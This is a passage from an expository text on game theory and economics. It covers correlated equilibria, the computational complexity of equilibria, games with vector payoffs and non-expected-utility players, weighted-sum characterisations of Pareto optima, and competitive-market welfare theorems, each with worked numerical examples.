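| **Hold** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Yield** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each player holds or yields with equal probability and has an expected payoff of 2. A mediator can instead choose with equal probability among the three cells with nonzero payoffs, which gives each player an expected payoff of 8/3. A player told to hold knows that the other will yield, so holding gives 4 and yielding gives 3. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to hold or yield, and expects 2 from either choice. The result is not Pareto-optimal, because each player would get 3 if both yielded.

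The general theorem uses extreme points, which are points of a convex set that do not lie strictly between two others, like the corners of a square. The correlated equilibria of a finite game form a convex set. An objective that is linear in the probabilities, such as the total expected payoff, reaches its maximum over this set at an extreme point and, except in special cases, only there. If a Nash equilibrium is not an extreme point, then for almost any such objective, some correlated equilibrium does better.

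Rudov and colleagues prove that in a generic game, a Nash equilibrium is an extreme point of the set of correlated equilibria exactly when at most two players randomise. Counting explains the simplest case, where each of n players has two strategies. At most 2n incentive inequalities define the correlated equilibria, so an extreme point can give positive probability to at most 2n + 1 strategy profiles. When all n players randomise independently, all 2ⁿ profiles have positive probability. With three players, that is 8 profiles, one more than the limit of 7.

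When players randomise over very different numbers of strategies, the proof must combine counting with the requirement that the other players' probabilities make each player indifferent among all the strategies that player uses. In a generic game, this limits how many strategies one player can mix over, given how many the others use.

An extreme point of the set of correlated equilibria isn't necessarily a good equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium of battle of the sexes is an extreme point because the couple are more likely to miss each other in it than in any other correlated equilibrium.

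When three or more players randomise in an equilibrium of a generic game, some correlated equilibrium has a higher total payoff, but a gain for every player is harder to guarantee. Rudov and colleagues prove that some correlated equilibrium makes every player better off in a generic n-player game if at least 8 + log₂ n players randomise, which is possible only in games with at least 12 players. Every player can also gain in some smaller games. In the three-player version of matching pennies above, a mediator can choose with equal probability among the six profiles in which at least one player wins, which raises each player's expected payoff from 0 to 1/3.

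The benefit can be substantial in large groups. Rudov and colleagues consider a group whose members each decide whether to join an activity. Staying out gives a payoff of 0, and joining gives 8θ(1 − θ) − 1 when a fraction θ of the group joins, so joining is better than staying out only if θ is roughly between 0.15 and 0.85. As the group grows, everybody's payoff tends to 0 in every Nash equilibrium, because people keep joining or leaving until they have nothing to gain by switching.

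A mediator can do better, achieving an average payoff of about 0.41 per person. With probability 0.23 the mediator tells everyone to stay out, and otherwise tells a randomly chosen 65 per cent to join. Those told to stay out do not know whether anyone else is joining, and the risk of joining alone is just high enough to deter them. Without incentive constraints, the best plan would have about 60 per cent join every time, for an average of 0.55.

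### How hard such equilibria are to find

The games in this section are small enough to solve by hand, but larger ones can take many more steps. Complexity theory studies how the number of steps in a calculation grows with the size of the problem. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. A question is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every question in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm answers an NP-hard question in every case.

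Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel (1989) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium that gives each player at least a stated payoff. The same question is easy for correlated equilibria, because the inequalities that define them are linear in the probabilities. Gatti and colleagues credit Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm (2008) with proving that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has a strong equilibrium, and report that the problem is NP-complete when the number of players is fixed. A two-player game has a strong equilibrium exactly when it has a weakly Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium.

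The difficulty comes entirely from mixed equilibria. An algorithm can check all the pure profiles of a two-player table in polynomial time, but the number of possible sets of strategies to mix over grows exponentially. Gatti and colleagues construct two-player games with m strategies per player that have a single strong equilibrium, in which each player mixes over up to half of their strategies. A method that searches the possible sets one by one may have to examine on the order of 2ᵐ of them.

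However, these hard cases depend on payoffs that lie exactly on a line, so a small change to the payoffs can remove them. *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* uses this fact in an algorithm for two-player games, which checks the pure profiles first and searches for mixed equilibria only if the payoffs in some small part of the table lie on a suitable line. If random noise, however small, disturbs every payoff, the probability of finding such a line is zero, and the algorithm finishes in polynomial time. So for almost all two-player games, checking the pure profiles is enough to find a weakly Pareto-optimal equilibrium or establish that there is none.

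Finding any Nash equilibrium is a different kind of problem, because one always exists. It belongs to PPAD, a class of search problems whose solutions must exist for the same reason that a path with a beginning must also have an end, if it never branches and can visit only finitely many places. An algorithm can compute each step of the path quickly, but the path may be exponentially long. A PPAD-complete problem is one in this class that is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a finite game is PPAD-complete even with two players, and Gatti and colleagues note that small random changes to the payoffs are not expected to make it easy.

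Christos Papadimitriou, Emmanouil-Vasileios Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Manolis Zampetakis (2022) proved that computing an equilibrium to within a stated error is also PPAD-complete for concave games in general. The problem remains PPAD-complete when each player chooses numbers between fixed limits and every payoff is a polynomial of bounded degree that is strongly concave in the player's own strategy. The duopoly fits this description, and its firms reach equilibrium quickly by repeatedly choosing best replies, but there may be no similarly quick method for games with many players and less regular payoffs.

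## Players who judge a lottery by its average: a game with no equilibrium

In an ordinary finite game, a player's expected payoff is linear, and therefore concave, in their own mixing probabilities. Concavity is no longer guaranteed when each outcome gives a player several quantities and the player judges a strategy by the average amount of each.

*On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a commuter who wants a trip to be both quick and comfortable. Suppose the commuter's utility from a pair of scores (v₁, v₂) is v₁v₂, and the scores are (0, 2) one day and (2, 0) the next. Each trip has utility 0, so the average utility is 0, but the average pair of scores is (1, 1), which has utility 1.

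Both calculations can be reasonable. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*, recommend averaging the utilities when the player cares about a single play, and taking the utility of the average when the game is played many times and the player cares only about the long-run average. The two calculations give the same result whenever the utility function is linear.

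Nash's theorem holds for players who average utilities, but it can fail for players who take the utility of the average. In the first case, replacing the vector in each cell of the table with its utility gives an ordinary finite game. A concave utility function then only means that the player is risk-averse, and so likes the average of two outcomes for certain at least as much as a coin toss between them. Expected utility is still linear in the probabilities.

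### The balancing game

Rădulescu and colleagues prove this with a game for two players. Each picks 0, 1 or 2, and both receive the pair (4 − s, s), where s is the sum of their choices. Player 1's utility, v₁² + v₂², is convex and higher when the pair is less balanced, while Player 2's utility, v₁v₂, is higher when it is more balanced.

Let m₁ and m₂ be the averages of the players' choices when they randomise. Each can be any number from 0 to 2. With S = m₁ + m₂, the average pair is (4 − S, S), and the utilities are

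u₁ = (4 − S)² + S² = 8 + 2(S − 2)²,
u₂ = S(4 − S) = 4 − (S − 2)².

For any m₁, player 2's only best average is m₂ = 2 − m₁, which makes S equal to 2. So S would have to be 2 in any equilibrium. But u₁ is at its minimum when S = 2, so player 1 gains from any change in m₁. The game therefore has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

Although the game has no equilibrium, every profile is Pareto-optimal, because u₁ + 2u₂ = 16 at every profile and so one player can gain only if the other loses. The prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, has a single equilibrium, which is not Pareto-optimal.

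If the players average utilities instead, the payoffs depend on the sum as follows.

| Sum of choices | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 16 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| **Player 2** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

This version has an equilibrium in which player 2 picks 1 and player 1 tosses a fair coin between 0 and 2. Player 1 gets 10 either way. Player 2 gets 3, and would average only 2 by switching to 0 or 2. If player 1 judged the coin toss by its average pair, (2, 2), its utility would be only 8. Player 1 would then do better by always picking 0, which gives (3, 1) and a utility of 10.

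### The step that quasi-concavity restores

The Kakutani proof uses quasi-concavity to show that each player's set of best replies is convex, and this step fails in the balancing game. If m₂ is below 1, player 1's best reply is to pick 0 with certainty, and if m₂ is above 1, it is to pick 2 with certainty. At m₂ = 1 both are best replies, but every mixture of them is worse. Player 1's best average therefore jumps from 0 to 2 and skips m₁ = 1, the only value that could have been part of an equilibrium.

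Ropke and colleagues prove that a finite game of this kind has a mixed equilibrium if every player's utility function is continuous and quasi-concave. When the other players' strategies are fixed, the average vector is linear in a player's own probabilities, so mixing two strategies produces a vector on the line between their vectors. Because the utility function is quasi-concave, the player's payoff is therefore quasi-concave in those probabilities. The best replies still form a convex set, and the rest of the proof holds.

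A game can lack an equilibrium even when every player has a convex utility function. Ropke and colleagues give a two-by-two example in which both players have the utility v₁² + v₂². A player with a strictly convex utility function randomises only between strategies that give the same average vector, and no two strategies in this game do.

Pure equilibria depend less on how players treat averages. Nothing is random in a pure profile, so both methods give the same utilities. Ropke and colleagues show that a pure equilibrium for players who take the utility of the average is always an equilibrium for players who average their utilities. The converse holds if the utility functions are quasi-convex, because then no mixed deviation can beat the best pure one.

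### An equilibrium that is Pareto-optimal

Now suppose player 1 cares only about the first quantity, so that u₁ = 4 − S, and player 2 is unchanged. Player 1 wants S as small as possible and always picks 0. Player 2 responds by always picking 2, which gives the average pair (2, 2) and payoffs of 2 and 4. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

This equilibrium is Pareto-optimal. Player 2's payoff reaches its maximum only at S = 2, so any profile with a different S makes player 2 worse off, and every profile with S = 2 gives player 1 a payoff of 2. However, the equilibrium maximises a weighted sum λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ only if λ₁ = 0, because the derivative of the sum with respect to S is −λ₁ at S = 2.

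This equilibrium is efficient because player 2 can completely offset player 1's choice and so reach player 2's best outcome in the whole game. The quasi-concave utilities explain only why the equilibrium exists.

The same thing can happen when a player randomises. In another example from Ropke and colleagues, two residents, an amateur and an athlete, share a small gym, and each either runs or lifts weights. The table gives each resident's gains in fitness and strength, with the amateur's pair first.

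| | Athlete runs | Athlete lifts |
|---|---|---|
| **Amateur runs** | (4, 1), (4, 1) | (5, 1), (1, 4) |
| **Amateur lifts** | (1, 4), (5, 1) | (1, 3), (1, 3) |

The amateur judges each workout separately, with utility v₁² + v₂, and always prefers to run. The athlete trains regularly and judges a routine by the product of the average gains. When the amateur runs, the athlete gets 4 from always running or always lifting, but 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 from doing each half the time. So the athlete strictly prefers to randomise. In an ordinary finite game, by contrast, a player who mixes is indifferent between the strategies in the mixture.

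This equilibrium is Pareto-optimal too. If the amateur lifted with probability z, the most the athlete could get would be

(15 − z²)² / (4(9 − z²)),

which falls as z rises. The athlete's 6.25 is therefore the highest payoff possible, and no other profile achieves it. The amateur gets 21.5 on average and would get 26 if the athlete always lifted, but the athlete's payoff would then drop to 4.

### Players who do not maximise expected payoff

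Economists had met the same problem much earlier, in the theory of choice under risk. Expected-utility theory rests partly on the independence axiom: someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B should still prefer A when each is mixed with the same chance of a third lottery C. Together with more basic axioms, this makes preferences linear in the probabilities. Many people violate the independence axiom in experiments. In *Equilibrium without Independence*, Crawford (1990) asks what happens to Nash equilibrium when players violate it.

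Crawford's players have preferences that depend continuously, but possibly nonlinearly, on the probabilities of the prizes. Any such preference can be written as a utility function of an average vector. The vector has one entry for each prize, equal to 1 if the player wins that prize and 0 otherwise, so its average is the list of probabilities. Crawford notes that games with vector outcomes fit the framework, so the theorem of Ropke and colleagues is best seen as an application of the 1952 theorem on pure equilibria.

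Quasi-concavity is a strong assumption about real people. Crawford cites an experiment in which Coombs and Huang asked people to rank two lotteries and a random mixture of them. Linear preferences could not explain 45 per cent of the answers. Of these, 59 per cent fitted strict quasi-concavity (a taste for mixing) and 41 per cent fitted strict quasi-convexity (a distaste for it).

Even a simple game can have no equilibrium when players dislike mixing. In Crawford's example, player 1 wins a from player 2 if both choose their first strategy, and b if both choose their second. Otherwise no money changes hands. If a and b are positive and different, and at least one player has strictly quasi-convex preferences, the game has no equilibrium.

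Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, study this game with players who value a random payoff X at its expectation minus its variance, a common way to model caution in finance. That value is

E[X] − E[X²] + (E[X])².

The first two terms are linear in the player's own probabilities and the third is the square of a linear function, so the value is convex. It is again a utility applied to an average vector, here the average of (X, X²). This differs from ordinary risk aversion, in which utility is concave in money but expected utility is still linear in the probabilities, so Nash's theorem holds. Subtracting the variance makes the value convex in the probabilities, and the theorem can fail. If the player enjoys risk and adds the variance instead, the value is concave and the theorem still holds.

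Take a = 1 and b = 2, and suppose that player 1 subtracts the variance while player 2 cares only about expected payoff. No pure equilibrium exists, because player 1 wants a match and player 2 wants to avoid one. Player 2 mixes only if player 1 chooses the first strategy with probability 2/3. Player 1 is indifferent between the two pure strategies when player 2 chooses the first with probability 1 − 1/√3, or about 0.42. Each is then worth about 0.18 to player 1, but the mixture that puts probability 2/3 on the first is worth 0.06. If player 2 chooses the first strategy with any other probability, player 1 strictly prefers one of the pure strategies. Player 1 therefore never mixes, and the game has no equilibrium.

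Fiat and Papadimitriou prove that such failures are common. In almost all games, a player whose valuation is strictly convex in their own probabilities uses a pure strategy in every equilibrium. If all the players have such valuations, only pure equilibria can exist. A large random game has a pure equilibrium with probability about 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, so about 37 per cent of such games have no equilibrium. Deciding whether a given two-player game has an equilibrium when both players subtract the variance is also NP-complete.

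Crawford's remedy is the **equilibrium in beliefs**, in which the probabilities describe what players believe about each other. Each player assigns probabilities to the opponent's best replies, but the opponent need not randomise. Every finite two-player game has such an equilibrium if the players' preferences are continuous. If the preferences are also quasi-concave, an equilibrium in beliefs is the same as a Nash equilibrium.

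In the balancing game, suppose player 2 picks 1 and player 1 picks either 0 or 2 without randomizing. Player 2 does not know which and thinks the two equally likely. Player 1 gets a utility of 10 from (3, 1) or (1, 3), while player 2 expects the average pair (2, 2), which has a utility of 4. So u₁ + 2u₂ is 18, although it is 16 at every actual profile. The sum can exceed 16 only because player 1 knows which number was picked and player 2 does not.

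A mediator can produce the same situation by privately telling player 1 which number to pick. Rădulescu and colleagues propose a correlated equilibrium in which the mediator recommends 0 with probability 3/4 and 2 with probability 1/4, while player 2 picks 1. They assume that each player takes the average after hearing the recommendation, and they check only deviations to a single number. But player 2 could raise their payoff from 3.75 to 4 by mixing equally between 1 and 2. If the mediator recommends 0 and 2 with equal probability, player 2 can no longer gain this way, so their conclusion that such an equilibrium can exist still holds. If the players instead average over all the recommendations they might receive, no correlated equilibrium exists either.

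### Pareto–Nash equilibrium

All of this assumes that each player has a definite utility function. If players cannot say how much of one quantity is worth a unit of another, we can use a weaker equilibrium concept. A profile is a Pareto–Nash equilibrium of a game with vector payoffs if no player can, by changing only their own strategy, raise the average of one of their quantities without lowering the average of another. "Pareto" here refers to a single player's quantities, but Zhukovskiy's group uses "Pareto–Nash equilibrium" to mean an ordinary Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium dominates.

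A Pareto–Nash equilibrium in the vector sense need not be Pareto-optimal among the players. When each player has only one quantity, it is just a Nash equilibrium, which may not be Pareto-optimal. In *On Existence, Mixtures, Computation and Efficiency in Multi-objective Games*, Ismaili (2018) therefore treats the efficiency of these equilibria as a separate question and measures it by comparing the players' total of each quantity with the efficient totals.

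In the balancing game, every profile is a Pareto–Nash equilibrium, because the two quantities always add up to 4 and a player can raise one only by lowering the other. The concept is therefore no help in predicting which profile the players will choose.

Lloyd Shapley proved in *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs* (1956) that these equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the ordinary games in which each player maximises a weighted sum of their own quantities, with positive weights. The weights may differ between players, and finding every equilibrium requires trying all positive weights. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium for any such choice of weights, so at least one always exists. Allowing some weights to be zero gives a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which no player can raise all their quantities at once.

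One half of the proof is the familiar argument that a maximiser of a positively weighted sum is undominated. The other half is the converse. When the other players' strategies are fixed, the average vectors a player can reach form a convex set with flat faces and finitely many corners, and every undominated point of such a set maximises some sum with positive weights. Shapley points out that this can fail for a set with a curved boundary, such as a ball, where some undominated points maximise only sums with at least one zero weight.

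A direct fixed-point proof is harder. Somasundaram and Baras (2009), in *Pareto Nash Replies for Multi-Objective Games*, observe that a player's undominated replies need not form a convex set, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply to them directly. Suppose a player's three pure strategies give (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4). All three are undominated, but mixing the first and last equally gives (2.5, 2.5), which is worse than (3, 3) in both quantities.

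Somasundaram and Baras offer a different proof, but it assumes that a mixture can dominate a strategy only if some pure strategy does. An example from Ismaili shows this is wrong. If three pure strategies give payoffs (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1), neither (1, 4) nor (4, 1) dominates (2, 2), but a fair coin toss between them averages (2.5, 2.5), which does dominate it. Shapley's use of weighted sums avoids both difficulties.

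*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Wang, 2025) extends Shapley's description to Markov games, in which players act over several steps and their actions affect the situation they face next. The Pareto–Nash equilibria are again exactly the Nash equilibria for positive weights, and at least one always exists. The extension is not immediate because a player's average vector depends on whole sequences of situations and actions, and it is not obvious that the vectors a player can reach form a convex set.

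Wang prefers this concept to fixed utility functions, partly because averaging utilities can lead a player to a dominated choice. Suppose one option gives (0.4, 0.4), two others give (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the player's utility is √v₁ + √v₂. A player who averages utilities takes the first option, because its utility is about 1.26 and the others have 1 each. But a coin toss between the other two gives (0.5, 0.5) on average, which is more of both quantities. This is a good objection if the player will face the choice many times and can pool the results. A player who chooses only once would get (0, 1) or (1, 0) from the coin toss, never (0.5, 0.5), and so has no reason to regret taking the balanced option.

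## Dividing goods between two people: weighted sums and Pareto optima

A problem without any strategic choices is the easiest place to see why convexity decides whether every Pareto optimum maximises some weighted sum. Two people divide one unit of a good, and person 1 gets a share s. Suppose their utilities are

u₁ = √s and u₂ = √(1 − s).

Since u₁² = s and u₂² = 1 − s, every division that wastes nothing satisfies u₁² + u₂² = 1. These divisions form a quarter circle from (u₁, u₂) = (1, 0) to (0, 1). All of them are Pareto-optimal, because one person can get more only if the other gets less. Wasteful divisions lie inside the quarter circle.

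The weighted sum λ₁√s + λ₂√(1 − s) has a derivative of zero when the two utilities are in the same ratio as the weights, which gives

s = λ₁² / (λ₁² + λ₂²).

With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the shares are 0.36 and 0.64, the utilities are 0.6 and 0.8, and the weighted sum is 1. In the picture, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and a larger sum moves the line outwards. The line 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂ = 1 is the farthest line out that still meets the quarter circle, and it touches the quarter circle only at (0.6, 0.8).

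### The converse theorem

To prove the converse, we start from a Pareto optimum and find the line. On the quarter circle this is the tangent at that point, but the argument also works for any number of people and for frontiers with corners or flat stretches.

Let V be the set of attainable utility vectors together with everything below them, so that V also contains every vector that gives each person the same as an attainable one or less. Suppose that V is convex and that u* is Pareto-optimal. Let B be the set of vectors that give everyone strictly more than u*. B is convex too, and it shares no point with V, since otherwise some feasible outcome would make everyone better off than at u*. Some straight line, or a plane in higher dimensions, separates any two convex sets that share no point. There are therefore numbers λᵢ, not all zero, with

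Σ λᵢvᵢ ≤ Σ λᵢbᵢ for every v in V and every b in B.

No λᵢ is negative, because if one were, raising the corresponding bᵢ far enough would push the right-hand side below the left. B contains points as close to u* as we like, so Σ λᵢvᵢ ≤ Σ λᵢuᵢ* for every v in V. The Pareto optimum u* therefore maximises a non-negative weighted sum over V.

The proof uses only the fact that no outcome makes everyone strictly better off, so it also covers weakly Pareto-optimal points. Conversely, any maximiser of a weighted sum with non-negative weights is at least weakly Pareto-optimal. When V is convex, the weakly Pareto-optimal points are therefore exactly the maximisers of such sums. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) trace this result to Menahem Yaari in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*.

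Joint concavity and a convex set of outcomes make V convex. If x and y are feasible outcomes, so is any point tx + (1 − t)y between them, because the set is convex. By joint concavity, each person's utility at that point is at least t uᵢ(x) + (1 − t)uᵢ(y). The weighted average of the two utility vectors is therefore in V, because it lies at or below an attainable vector. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which lies below the utilities of about (0.71, 0.71) from an equal split of the good.

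### Weights of zero

The theorem guarantees only non-negative weights, and at each end of the quarter circle one weight has to be zero. If person 1 gets everything, the utilities are (1, 0), and the division is Pareto-optimal. But giving person 2 a small share ε would raise their utility by √ε and lower person 1's by only about ε/2. For ε = 0.0001, the gain is 0.01 and the loss is about 0.00005. If person 2's weight is positive, however small, a small enough share therefore raises the weighted sum, so (1, 0) maximizes the sum only when that weight is zero.

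Weights of zero can also select outcomes that are not Pareto-optimal, as in Nash's two-by-two game. Che and colleagues give an example with one unit each of two goods. Person 1's utility is their amount of the first good, and person 2's is their amount of the second good plus the square root of their amount of the first. With weights of 1 and 0, person 1 gets all of the first good, but the weighted sum is the same however the second is divided. Person 1 has no use for the second good, so the outcome is Pareto-optimal only if person 2 gets all of it, which gives utilities of (1, 1). As before, no positive weights select that point.

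Che and colleagues identify two cases where maximising weighted sums finds exactly the Pareto optima. If people divide goods, have concave utilities and always want more of every good, then the maximisers of non-negative weighted sums are exactly the Pareto optima, as in the square-root example. If each utility is concave and made of finitely many flat pieces, and finitely many linear constraints define the feasible set, then every Pareto optimum maximises a sum with positive weights. The same holds for the flat-sided sets in Shapley's theorem on vector payoffs.

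For other convex problems, one of three ways to deal with the gap is to take limits. Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved in 1953 that when the attainable set is closed and convex, every Pareto optimum is a limit of points that maximise positively weighted sums. In the division problem, weights of 1 and 0.1 give person 2 a share of about 0.0099, and weights of 1 and 0.01 give about 0.0001. As person 2's weight falls towards 0, the utilities approach (1, 0).

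With three people, however, a limit of such points may not be Pareto-optimal. The following is a simpler version of an example that Che and colleagues adapt from the 1953 paper. Persons 1 and 2 can divide the unit as before while person 3 gets nothing, or all three can accept a fixed outcome with utilities (0, 1, 1), or they can draw lots between such outcomes. If person 1's share is 0.01, the utilities are about (0.1, 0.995, 0), and this point maximises the sum with weights of 0.1, 0.995 and 0.004. As person 1's share shrinks, each point still maximises a sum with similar positive weights, but the utilities approach (0, 1, 0), which (0, 1, 1) dominates.

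Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, excluded points such as (1, 0) instead. A Pareto optimum is properly efficient if there is a number M such that, whenever an alternative gives somebody a gain, at least one other person loses at least 1/M of that gain. Geoffrion proved that with joint concavity and a convex feasible set, the properly efficient points are exactly those that maximise a sum with positive weights. At (0.6, 0.8), person 1 can gain at most 4/3 of what person 2 loses, and person 2 can gain at most 3/4 of what person 1 loses, so M = 4/3 is enough. At (1, 0) no M is large enough, because the ratio of gain to loss grows without limit as ε shrinks.

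Geoffrion regarded such points as anomalies that no decision-maker would want, but whether a point is one depends on how we measure utility. If we replace the square roots with s and 1 − s, each person still ranks the divisions in the same order, but (1, 0) now maximises the equally weighted sum, so it is properly efficient. Rescaling utilities in this way can change which points are properly efficient without changing which are Pareto-optimal.

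Che, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima*, characterised all Pareto optima by maximising weighted sums in rounds, with at most as many rounds as people. The first round maximises a weighted sum in which some weights may be zero. Each later round maximises a new weighted sum among the outcomes left by the previous round, and gives positive weight to more people, until everyone has a positive weight. An outcome is Pareto-optimal exactly when some such sequence of weights selects it.

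In the example with two goods, the first round maximises person 1's utility and the second selects (1, 1) from the remaining outcomes. In the three-person example, (0, 1, 0) survives a first round in which only person 2 counts, but it loses to (0, 1, 1) once person 3 also counts. The rounds are equivalent to a single sum in which some people have infinitesimal weights, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number.

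### Utilities that reward large shares

Suppose instead that the good is of little use in small amounts, so that the utilities are s² and (1 − s)². One person can gain only if the other loses, so every division that wastes nothing is still Pareto-optimal among sure divisions. But the frontier is now √u₁ + √u₂ = 1, which bends towards (0, 0).

An equal split gives each person a payoff of 1/4, so the weighted sum is (λ₁ + λ₂)/4, which is at most half of the larger weight. Giving the whole unit to the person with the larger weight makes the sum equal to that weight. The equal split therefore never maximizes the weighted sum, whatever the weights. With equal weights, it gives the lowest sum of any division that uses the whole unit.

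A fair coin toss for the whole unit gives each person an expected utility of 1/2, twice as much as the equal split. So the equal split is no longer Pareto-optimal once lotteries are feasible.

Lotteries make the attainable set convex. A lottery's expected utilities are the probability-weighted average of the utility vectors it can lead to. Using a biased coin to choose between two lotteries gives a third lottery whose expected utilities lie on the straight line between those of the first two. With squared utilities, the attainable set becomes a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the frontier is the line u₁ + u₂ = 1. Equal weights now select every point on the frontier, including the coin toss, while unequal weights select only a corner. With square-root utilities, lotteries add nothing, because both people are risk-averse.

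The same coin has to decide for both people. In a game where the players randomise independently, the attainable set can have the same inward bend. Suppose two players each choose A or B. Player 1 gets 1 if both choose A, player 2 gets 1 if both choose B, and all other payoffs are 0. If they choose A with probabilities p and q, their expected payoffs are pq and (1 − p)(1 − q). As in every finite game, each payoff is concave in the player's own probability. But √(pq) is at most (p + q)/2, and √((1 − p)(1 − q)) is at most 1 − (p + q)/2, so

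√u₁ + √u₂ ≤ 1,

which is the frontier for squared utilities again. At p = q = 1/2 each player gets 1/4. No independent mixture dominates that profile, and no weighted sum selects it. Own-strategy concavity is therefore too weak for the converse theorem.

Tu and Juang prove that independent mixing in a finite game never produces a frontier that curves outwards like the quarter circle. Every point on such a curve would be an extreme point of the payoff region, but each extreme point comes from a pure profile, and a finite game has only finitely many of those.

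### A market that maximises a weighted sum

In these examples somebody has to choose the weights. In a competitive market they follow from who owns what.

Suppose there is one unit each of two goods, x and y, and both people have the utility

(1/3) ln x + (2/3) ln y.

Person 1 owns all of x and person 2 owns all of y. Both take prices as given, so they ignore any effect of their own trades on prices. Let x cost 1 per unit and y cost p. At a person's best affordable bundle, a little more money brings the same extra utility whichever good they spend it on:

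1/(3x) = 2/(3py).

Each person therefore spends a third of their income on x and two thirds on y. Person 1's income is 1, from selling x, and person 2's is p. Their total spending on x is (1 + p)/3, which must equal the value of the available x, 1, so p = 2. Person 1 ends up with 1/3 of each good, and person 2, whose income is 2, with 2/3 of each. This is a competitive equilibrium because, at these prices, the amount of each good that people want to buy equals the amount available.

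Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, showed that such an equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of utilities. Each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income, which is the extra utility from a little more money. Here the marginal utility of income is 1/(3x), or 1 for person 1 and 1/2 for person 2, so the weights are 1 and 2. The part of u₁ + 2u₂ that depends on x is

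(1/3) ln x₁ + (2/3) ln(1 − x₁),

where x₁ is the amount that person 1 gets. It is largest at x₁ = 1/3, and the same calculation for y also gives 1/3.

These weights work because a consumer buys each good until its marginal utility equals its price times the marginal utility of income. Multiplying the good's marginal utility by the weight cancels the marginal utility of income and leaves the price, which is the same for everyone. Moving a little of either good from one person to the other therefore leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Since the utilities are concave, the sum is at its maximum.

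Negishi used the weights to prove that an equilibrium exists. For any weights, some allocation maximises the weighted sum, and the price of each good is the rate at which that sum would rise with more of the good. But at those prices, people may not be able to afford what the allocation gives them. With equal weights in the example, each person gets half of each good, which costs 1.5 at prices of 1 and 2. Person 1 has only 1 to spend, so person 1's weight should fall and person 2's should rise. By Kakutani's theorem, there are weights for which each person's allocation costs exactly what that person has to spend. Negishi's proof requires continuous, increasing and concave utilities, and production without increasing returns to scale.

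### The first welfare theorem

The first welfare theorem states that a competitive equilibrium is Pareto-optimal. It assumes that people care only about their own goods, take prices as given and always have a use for more money.

Suppose some feasible allocation made one person better off than in the equilibrium and nobody worse off. The bundle of the person who gains would cost more than their income, since otherwise they would have bought it. The other person's bundle would cost at least their income, since otherwise they could have bought it and spent the leftover money to do better. The new allocation would therefore cost more than their combined income, which is 3 in the example. But all the goods in the economy together cost 1 + 2 = 3, so no feasible allocation can cost more.

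The proof uses no concavity or convexity. Those conditions matter for the second welfare theorem, under which every Pareto optimum is a competitive equilibrium for some distribution of ownership. According to *The Economy's Potential* (2022), the first theorem requires only a positive marginal utility of income, while the second depends on convexity. The usual proof of the second theorem is another separation argument, in which the separating line gives the prices.

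### A player who sets the prices

What a consumer can buy in a market depends on the prices, so a market is not quite an ordinary game. Debreu's existence theorem of 1952 covers generalised games, in which each player's permitted strategies can depend on what the others do. Two years later, Arrow and Debreu used it to prove that competitive equilibria exist.

They added a fictitious player who sets the prices. Each consumer chooses a bundle they can afford, and their payoff is the utility they get from it. The price-setter chooses non-negative prices that add up to 1, and its payoff is the value of excess demand at those prices. Excess demand is what consumers want to buy minus what is available.

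At prices of 1/2 each, the two people in the example together want 2/3 of a unit of x and 4/3 units of y, so the price-setter gains by making y more expensive. At prices of 1/3 for x and 2/3 for y, they want exactly one unit of each. Excess demand is then zero, so no prices give the price-setter a payoff above 0, and nobody gains by changing strategy.

In general, when consumers keep to their budgets, the total value of excess demand, which is the price-setter's payoff, cannot be positive. If consumers wanted more of some good than there is, the price-setter could get a positive payoff by putting the whole price on that good. So no good is in excess demand at an equilibrium. The general theorem needs further assumptions, such as that everyone owns a little of every good. The example violates this assumption, but we found its equilibrium directly.

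In both this generalised game and the duopoly, each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy, but only the generalised game has an efficient equilibrium. A consumer who takes a little more x leaves less for the other person, but must give up half as much y, because y costs twice as much as x. At the equilibrium, this extra y is just enough to compensate the other person. In the duopoly, a firm that makes an extra unit lowers its rival's profit by about 4 and pays nothing for it. The charge of 3 per unit that corrected the duopoly had the same role as prices have here.

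Whether an equilibrium is Pareto-optimal also depends on whose payoffs count. In the first welfare theorem, buyers and sellers count, but the fictitious price-setter does not, because its payoff is nobody's welfare. In the duopoly section, only the firms' profits counted. If the two firms took the price as given, each would expand output as long as the price was positive, until total output reached 12 and the price reached zero. Total surplus would be at its maximum of 72, but the firms would earn nothing.

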